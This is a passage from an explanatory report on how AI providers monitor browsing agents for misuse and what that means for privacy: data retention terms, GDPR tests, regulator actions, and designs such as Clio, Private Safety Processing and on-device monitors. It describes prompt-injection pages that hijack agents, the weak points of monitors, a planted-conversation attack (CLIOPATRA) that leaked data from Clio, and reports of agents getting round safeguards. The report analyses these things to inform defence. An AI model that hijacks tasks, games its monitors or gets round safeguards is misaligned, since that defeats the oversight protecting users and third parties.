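| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Text, screenshots and session data | Within 90 days, according to DataNorth | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | On by default for personal accounts |
| Claude in Chrome | Conversations, including screenshots | Within 30 days | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years | If the user allows it, for up to 5 years with identifying details removed |

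The 30- or 90-day limit starts only when the user deletes something. If a user never deletes a conversation, its screenshots stay in the account indefinitely, whichever limit applies. For Claude's computer use tool, Anthropic instead deletes screenshots automatically within 30 days by default.

Anthropic's longer retention periods start with an automated flag, and its terms don't require a person to confirm the violation. If only 15% of these flags were correct, about 85% of the conversations Anthropic kept for up to two years would come from people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI exempts chats it has to keep for security or legal reasons from its 30-day rule but sets no upper limit, so users can't tell from its terms when a flagged chat will be deleted.

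A monitor can also create records. When Claude works in Chrome without asking for approval at each step, an automated check may analyze the latest screenshot before Claude acts. Anthropic can keep a copy of that screenshot in its record of the check, and its safety page gives no separate deletion period for the copy.

OpenAI allows a limited number of its staff and outside contractors to read users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, help with a support request or a fault, handle legal matters, or improve its models unless the user has opted out. It requires them to complete privacy training first and logs every access. At Anthropic, safety reviewers can open the conversations behind a report on a user's activity. In the inbox example, a reviewer investigating a suspected injection could therefore end up reading the sister's email.

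### Safety, memory, training and advertising

A provider may use the same trace for several purposes, and a setting that stops one use often does not stop the others. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* treats memory, training and advertising as separate settings.

| Purpose | Example | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | OpenAI may keep a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days | Very little |
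| Memory | The agent remembers that the user prefers morning flights | The user can turn memory off and delete saved facts |
| Training | Conversations help to improve future models | The user can opt out |
| Advertising | Ads reflect the user's interests | Separate settings where OpenAI shows ads |

The separation isn't complete. ChatGPT can still use some earlier context in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user clicks thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even after an opt-out. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for vetted security specialists, despite an opt-out, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

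Similarly, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train the models its safeguards team works with, even if the user has not allowed general training. This helps its monitors learn from real misuse, but some of the training examples will come from honest users.

If a user allows training, whether an email can become training data also depends on how Claude reads it. Anthropic may train on data from the Chrome extension, but not on raw content from a connected service such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the conversation. The sister's email could therefore become training data if Claude read it on the screen, but normally would not if Claude fetched it through a connection to the mailbox.

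OpenAI says that deleting all chats in ChatGPT Atlas, its browser, does not delete the browser's memories or cookies. Atlas also shares diagnostic logs by default, and these can include publicly known web addresses. OpenAI says it does not sell users' data to advertisers or share users' conversations with them.

### The GDPR's tests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and the UK has a similar law. A woman who uses an agent to sort her private inbox is usually exempt, because the law excludes purely personal and household activities. The agent's provider is not exempt, and it owes duties both to her and to other people whose personal data is in her inbox, such as her sister.

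Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose. Under a related rule on storage, a company may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Monitors differ in what data they need and for how long. A monitor for prompt injection needs the page and the agent's next action while the task runs, and might need neither an hour later. To find the man with 480 fake reviews, a provider needs at least a month of records, but only of what his agents posted, not pictures of anyone's inbox. A single retention period for everything in a trace is therefore hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

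Purpose limitation requires a company to state why it collects data and not to reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. A provider that keeps screenshots to investigate fraud can't simply start using them to choose advertisements. Training a fraud monitor on them is easier to defend because the new purpose is close to the old one, but the provider must still consider how sensitive the screenshots are and how they are protected.

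The company also needs a legal basis, and for safety monitoring it may rely on legitimate interests. This basis has three steps:

1. The company must have a lawful interest. The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as an example.
2. It must need the data for that interest. If it could catch the same fraud with less data, it fails this step.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. What they could reasonably expect is part of this judgment.

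The second step becomes harder to pass as monitoring methods improve. OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers in which it normally sees only an alert's category and severity, which makes it harder to argue that a provider always needs the content. On the third step, the woman can expect some security checks on an agent she chose to use, but her sister has no reason to expect an AI company to store her email for 90 days. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the third step, but not the second, when a company needs the data to detect or prevent crime.

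Health data has stronger protection. The provider needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, in addition to legitimate interests. The woman can't give that consent on her sister's behalf. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that one sensitive item brings a whole set of data under the stricter rule if the company can't separate the items when it collects them. A screenshot of an inbox seems to be such a set. No court has yet applied the ruling to a browsing agent, but it's probably the hardest of these tests to meet for a provider that stores screenshots by default.

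It can also be unclear which company has these duties. The law firm Slaughter and May lists this among the new difficulties with agents, because several companies may be involved in one task. The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use data, from a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. A shop that builds an agent on another company's model would normally be the controller for the purchases. If the model's provider keeps the same traces for its own misuse monitoring, it is probably a controller too.

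### What regulators have done so far

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been unusually active on agents. In January 2026 its staff wrote in a report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of any agent they develop or deploy. The report expressly isn't guidance, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, but in May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents during 2026/27.

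On October 8, the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them. The commitments concern clearer explanations of training and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO accepts that some problems remain, such as how to remove someone's details from a model that has already learned from them. It had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

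The ICO then addressed individual products. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says Meta must make sure that "users and the wider public" can understand and control how Muse uses their data. "The wider public" would include people like the sister, who appear in a trace without having an account. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that OpenAI accepted a similar scheme when Dots launched in the UK, and calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds". Because the schemes are voluntary, they give the ICO information without adding to the companies' legal duties.

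The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company promises to delete screenshots within 30 days and keeps them for a year, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deceptive. A company that discloses that it keeps them for a year is much harder to challenge on that ground.

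In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

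A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law. The combination of subjects is awkward for providers because keeping more records may help them prove that their safeguards worked, but also gives them more to justify under their privacy policies.

### When a court demands the logs

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used the newspaper's articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

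The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI told users that it stored this material separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, to meet legal obligations. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI processes their content without storing it.

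OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the judge formally ended the order in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In November, the judge ordered it to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

The users in that sample were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had presumably never thought of their chats as possible evidence. The sample ended in November 2024, two months before Operator's launch, so it contained no screenshots from a browsing agent. Screenshots would be harder to anonymize than chats. Software can replace a name in text, but a screenshot of an inbox may show dozens of names, faces and account details, and their positions vary by website.

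### The dispute over keeping records

Investigators need old records because reports of harm often arrive late. Suppose a fraudster has an agent buy goods with a stolen card and deletes the conversation that evening. The cardholder notices the payment 45 days later. If the provider removes deleted data after 30 days, it no longer has the record of what the user asked for and where the goods went. If it kept deleted data for 90 days, it would still have that record and could compare the delivery address with those in other accounts. Keeping only flagged conversations wouldn't help if the monitor had missed this one.

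Records can also protect the accused. The club secretary banned for apparent spam could win her appeal more easily if a reviewer could read her messages and see that they went to members. A complete record would settle complaints like the one from the Brazilian farmer's lawyer, who said investigators had received only one side of the conversation.

Anthropic's retention policy for its most capable models favours investigators. Organisations that had been using Claude without data retention must turn retention on before they can use those models. OpenAI also stores abuse-monitoring logs of developers' use by default, for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers.

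Privacy advocates regard stored records as a danger, even when there is a good reason to create them. Privacy International's *ChatGPT* advises people to delete chats they won't return to, because an attacker or someone with access to their device might read them. The longer a provider retains records, the more a thief with one day's access could copy. If a provider records ten million screenshots a day and users delete them all immediately, it still holds about 300 million at any time under a 30-day retention limit and 900 million under a 90-day limit.

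The ShinyHunters thefts show that this is a realistic possibility. Agents' traces would attract the same kind of attack because they combine information that people normally keep in separate places, such as a bank, a pharmacy and a family inbox. The New York Times case shows a further risk that better security can't remove, because a court can order a provider to keep or hand over data even when its staff have done nothing wrong.

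Keeping records longer doesn't always help the accused either. Anthropic's terms allow it to keep a safety score for five years longer than the flagged conversation. If a user challenged a flag in the third year, the conversation might already be deleted, so nobody could check the score. The argument about wrongful bans supports keeping the conversation as long as the score, and deleting both once a reviewer finds that the flag was wrong.

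The case for keeping unflagged traces for 90 days depends on how many investigations need data more than 30 days old. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give that number in their retention terms. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether keeping Operator data for an extra 60 days has helped catch enough fraud to justify storing so many innocent people's screenshots.

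## Ways to detect misuse while keeping less data

A provider can store fewer screenshots by changing how its monitors work. It can judge each task as it happens and keep only the result, look for patterns across large groups of users, run the monitor on the user's own device, or process the data on hardware that prevents its staff from reading it. Each method gives up some evidence, which makes some kinds of misuse harder to find.

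### Keeping a score or the flagged part

The simplest option is for a monitor to read each step of a trace while the provider is already processing it. The provider then stores the monitor's score and deletes the content. For the woman who asked an agent to sort her inbox, the record might show that the agent read 50 emails and sent nothing, and that the monitor gave the task a low score for injection, but it would not mention her sister's biopsy.

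A provider can also keep flagged material and delete the rest. If its monitor had the same 0.34% false-positive rate as Operator's, a provider that recorded ten million screens a day would keep about 34,000 of them. With a 30-day retention limit, it would hold about a million screens at any time instead of 300 million, although nearly all of them would still come from innocent people.

Software can then remove some personal details from what is left. OpenAI has released a small model called Privacy Filter, which masks names, addresses, account numbers and five other kinds of personal data in text. It would mask the sister's name, but none of its categories covers a diagnosis. It would also mask the delivery address, which a fraud investigator might want to compare with addresses in other accounts.

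Judging tasks immediately works well against pages that try to hijack the agent, because the monitor needs only the page and the agent's next few actions. It can also catch a request that is clearly harmful by itself. The main drawback is that nobody can check the monitor's decisions later, so an honest user such as the club secretary would find it harder to appeal a ban.

The provider also can't search old traces with a better monitor. If it had kept the traces, it could update its monitor to catch a new kind of attack, run it on them, and warn users affected by attacks the old version missed. The old scores wouldn't help, because they come from the monitor that missed the attacks.

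Misuse spread over many accounts is even harder to detect. For the man who posted 480 fake reviews from 12 accounts, the provider would have 480 records, each showing a review with a low risk score. It could still count 40 reviews a month per account, but it would have lost the repeated sentences that connect the accounts. If it stored a hash of each review, it could find exact copies without keeping the text, but it couldn't find reviews that are only similar.

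### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has built a system, Private Safety Processing, that compares related tasks without showing their content to its staff. It previewed the system on August 19, 2026, for business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing monitors for these customers judge each interaction separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of an attacker whose requests might each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack.

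The AI consultancy Convective summarised OpenAI's technical guide in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Combined with OpenAI's announcement, its summary gives the following steps:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to cloud storage that belongs to the customer. They stay there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner.
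3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy of the record.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
5. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.

OpenAI's staff normally learn very little from an alert. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be only 100 possible alerts. The customer can investigate using its own records and may choose to share content with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

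The content still exists for 30 days, longer than the term "zero data retention" suggests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. Gogia thinks OpenAI wants to keep the alert itself and have the customer keep the case. That leaves most of the investigation to the customer.

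The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for its staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material. Its developer terms also let it withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for specific models after written notice. It can then keep encrypted logs on its own servers, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it can instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. So OpenAI expects that a serious investigation will sometimes need the content as well as the alert.

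OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on September 22, according to Convective. The August announcement included no recall or false-positive rate. Without those numbers, outsiders can't compare the system with a monitor whose human reviewers read the content.

### Whether consumers get the same protection

Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), so it doesn't protect people who use Dots on a Plus or Pro subscription. A company that builds its own browsing agent on OpenAI's models can qualify if it uses the Responses interface, which accepts screenshots from computer use. The agent's users would then benefit indirectly. OpenAI's separate Agents interface isn't eligible.

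In 2025 OpenAI described a similar plan for consumers. It said it was developing features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. Automated systems would still check for serious misuse, and the most critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, could go to human reviewers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer a finished system like this for consumer agents.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction for businesses. It had required businesses using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, but later said customers with zero data retention would be able to keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

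Storing records with the customer would be hard to adapt to consumer agents. A company has its own reasons to investigate an employee who uses an agent for fraud, but the review seller has no such reason to investigate himself, and if the records were in his own storage, he would control the evidence against him. A provider would probably have to store the encrypted records itself and let its automated systems decrypt them without his cooperation. Users would then have to trust the provider's promise that only those systems could decrypt the records.

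### How Clio analyses groups of conversations

A provider can also learn about misuse from groups, without anyone reading individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's system for doing this. Unlike hierarchical summarisation, which usually produces a report on one user, Clio groups conversations from many users by subject. It has five main steps:

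1. **Extract features.** A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simple facts such as the number of messages.
2. **Form clusters.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can put them in the same group, or cluster.
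3. **Remove small clusters.** Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe the rest.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Check the descriptions.** Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or small group.

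The clustering method is *k*-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the software starts with *k* points as centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats this until little changes. The aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

sum over all conversations of (distance from the conversation to its cluster's centre)².

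Clio can find types of misuse that nobody defined in advance and that the provider's classifiers weren't trained to recognise. If a hundred accounts asked for fake reviews in different words, the summaries of their conversations would be similar, so Clio could group the conversations even if none contained a suspicious phrase. Clio also arranges its clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad subject such as marketing and move down to specific tasks.

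The 2024 version cost about $49 to analyse 100,000 conversations, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens. A browsing agent's traces can be far longer. At the same prices, analysing 100,000 traces of 100,000 tokens each would cost around $2,500, which is still only two or three cents per trace.

### Clio's accuracy and the misuse it found

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations, which covered 18 harmful subjects such as drug manufacture. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlap between the subjects and to Claude's tendency to avoid engaging with such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial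 conversations.

Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce search-engine spam. Another cluster contained sexual role-play requests that all had the same complex structure. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases after staff reviewed them.

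The company also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations soon after releasing computer use. It used the results to improve its safeguards and act against accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts or what their users had done.

Clio can also show where other monitors make mistakes. The researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, and they missed many translations of sexually explicit text. An analyst could find these patterns from the clusters and correct the classifiers.

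Clio would normally miss a single fraud, which would either disappear into a large cluster of similar harmless tasks or be too unusual to form a cluster. It would also do little for the victim of a web page that hijacks their agent, because it analyses conversations after they have happened. At best, it could reveal that many agents had met the same attack.

Cluster descriptions can also make ordinary behaviour sound harmful. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. A description is therefore only a reason to investigate accounts, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automated action based on clusters alone.

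### How private Clio is

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy by having a model rate 5,000 conversations at different stages of processing. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% in the first summaries, and the model found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. In a separate test of 1,237 examples, the model correctly judged whether a text was private 98% of the time. However, the results would miss any kind of leak that the model couldn't recognise.

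These results apply to research on how people use Claude. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. It has good reason to do so, since a minimum of 50 accounts would remove a cluster made up of the review seller's 12. But the tests therefore provide little evidence about the privacy of people whose conversations the safety team analyses. Their protection depends mainly on Anthropic's limits on who can see the results.

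Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outsiders. In a pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations. When a study revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregate data to its safety team, so even the more private version can provide leads.

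Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies.

Other researchers consider this kind of protection too weak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio to make its descriptions reveal medical details from artificial patients' chats. They succeeded in up to 65% of cases, and Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

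Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but very difficult, because an attacker wouldn't know the research question or the sampling dates, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from enormous traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could learn a study's details, and that criminals already run large numbers of automated accounts. The 65% figure probably overstates the real risk, since the planted chats were certain to be in the sample. But the Imperial team worked from finished results, so its failure to identify anyone doesn't show that planting conversations wouldn't work. The attack also requires access to the output, so it is less of a threat to safety analyses that only a few staff can see.

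Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees of privacy, and cite a system called Urania that provides them. Differential privacy, a common guarantee of this kind, adds randomness to the results so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be hard to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions.

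A strong guarantee would also hide small campaigns. If *ε* is 0.1 per account, one account can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11. For the review seller's 12 accounts, the limit is e^1.2, or about 3.3. A report of fake reviews would be at most 3.3 times as likely with his accounts in the data as without them, so it would be weak evidence of his campaign. A campaign with thousands of accounts would be much easier to detect.

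### Detection on the user's own device

Browsers already use small AI models on people's computers to detect scams. Google announced such a feature for Chrome in May 2025. When a page shows signs of a fake technical-support scam, such as an attempt to lock the keyboard, a local model called Gemini Nano reads the page and works out its apparent purpose. Chrome sends the model's findings to Google's Safe Browsing service, which decides whether to warn the user. Google therefore learns something about the suspicious page, but the model reads the full text on the user's computer.

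An agent in the user's own browser could use a local monitor to detect prompt injection. The monitor would check each page as it loaded and pause the agent if it found an attack. The provider might learn only that a warning had appeared, or nothing at all. Unless the user agreed to send in the page, the provider couldn't study the attack or use it to protect other users.

Local monitoring improves privacy less if the agent's main model runs on the provider's servers, because the page has to go there anyway. It then removes only the need to keep a copy for safety checks. It helps even less with Operator or Dots, whose browsers run in the cloud, because the pages don't normally reach the user's device.

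A model that runs on a laptop or phone also has to be small. The smallest monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested missed most hijacked agents or flagged them too late. Small models may improve, and one trained for a single job can do better than a general model of the same size. But older phones will always limit how large the monitor can be, and users will notice if it drains the battery.

The other limit is that the user controls the machine. This doesn't matter much when a web page tries to hijack the agent, because the user wants the monitor to work. But the review seller has no reason to keep a program that reports him, and the provider can't be sure the program is still running as intended. A local monitor also has access only to activity on its own device, so it can't connect his 12 accounts unless it sends information about them to the provider.

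Many people object to monitoring on personal devices even when it works. The best-known dispute began in August 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple could have examined matching images only once an account had about 30 of them. It postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

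That October, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers set out the objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Once a phone can search its owner's files and report what it finds, a government could order the company to search for something else, such as political material. The owner couldn't easily tell what the phone was searching for. The search would also take place on a device that holds most of a person's private life, including things they never meant to share.

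Apple replied that its system would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and would use only entries supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. It also reasonably argued that checking photos on the phone revealed less to Apple than searching everyone's photos on its servers. Apple promised to refuse government demands to add other material, but it can keep that promise only where the law allows it to refuse.

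Chrome's scam detector raises less of this concern because it is meant to warn the device's owner, whereas Apple's system would have reported the owner to someone else. The same distinction applies to agents. A local monitor that warns the user about a page trying to hijack the agent protects the user, but one that reports the user's requests to the provider is much closer to Apple's plan, especially if it can also read files unrelated to the agent's task.

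### Protected hardware

The provider can instead keep the monitor on its own servers but prevent its staff from reading the data there. This relies on hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrators. Before sending any data, the user's device requests proof of what software the server is running. A chip in the server signs a hash of the software, and the device compares the hash with a published list. This check is called remote attestation. If it succeeds, the device encrypts the data so that only that server can decrypt it.

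Apple has used a system of this kind for consumer AI since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed the servers without the remote-access tools administrators normally use to inspect a running system. The servers delete the user's data after returning the answer. Apple also publishes the servers' software for outside researchers to examine, and its devices do not send requests to a server running anything else.

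As Apple described Private Cloud Compute at launch, it has some protection against abuse of the service but no monitor that looks for misuse across requests. Devices use single-use tokens to prove they are entitled to send a request without revealing whose it is, which helps keep out unauthorised traffic. A filter that judges a single request could run beside the model, but the rule against keeping any data after a request leaves no history in which to find a pattern. The system was also built for requests such as rewriting a text, which carry less risk than sending emails or buying things on other people's websites.

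Protected hardware can also support a monitor that compares activity over a longer period. A provider could store encrypted traces that only approved software can open, compare them inside the protected servers, and release only the names of suspicious accounts. This might catch the review seller without any employee reading the woman's inbox. But attestation proves only which software is running. The hardware would also run published software that sends every flagged screenshot to a reviewer, so someone still has to examine what the software is allowed to release.

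OpenAI is exploring this approach. Tetali, who leads the company's work on privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that protected hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access to users' data. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. If a monitor wrongly flags a user, staff may be unable to read the evidence unless the user shares it. If the monitor breaks down, engineers can't look at the input that caused the failure. Updates in response to new attacks would also take longer, because users' devices would accept a new version only after the provider had published it. Outside researchers would have little time to examine an urgent update.

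### The methods compared

None of the methods works well against all three threats in the table, but a provider could combine them. For example, it could judge pages immediately and then delete them, while keeping a month of encrypted records of only what its agents post in public. The table assumes that the monitor is reasonably accurate.

| Method | Hijacking page | Harmful single task | Campaign over many accounts |
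|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at once and keep a score or the flagged part | Good, because the monitor can pause the agent in time | Good if the request looks harmful by itself, but a deleted trace makes appeals hard | Weak with scores alone; Private Safety Processing compares related interactions, for businesses only |
| Aggregate analysis, as in Clio | Too late for the victim, but may reveal an attack on many agents | Poor, because rare cases get lost in large clusters | Good for large campaigns; small ones require weaker privacy protection |
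| Detection on the user's device | Useful if the browser runs there, though small models miss more | Weak, because the user controls the machine | Almost none unless devices report to the provider |
| Protected hardware | As good as the monitor running inside it | As good as the monitor, but staff can't easily check its decision | Possible if the system keeps encrypted records, which Apple's doesn't |
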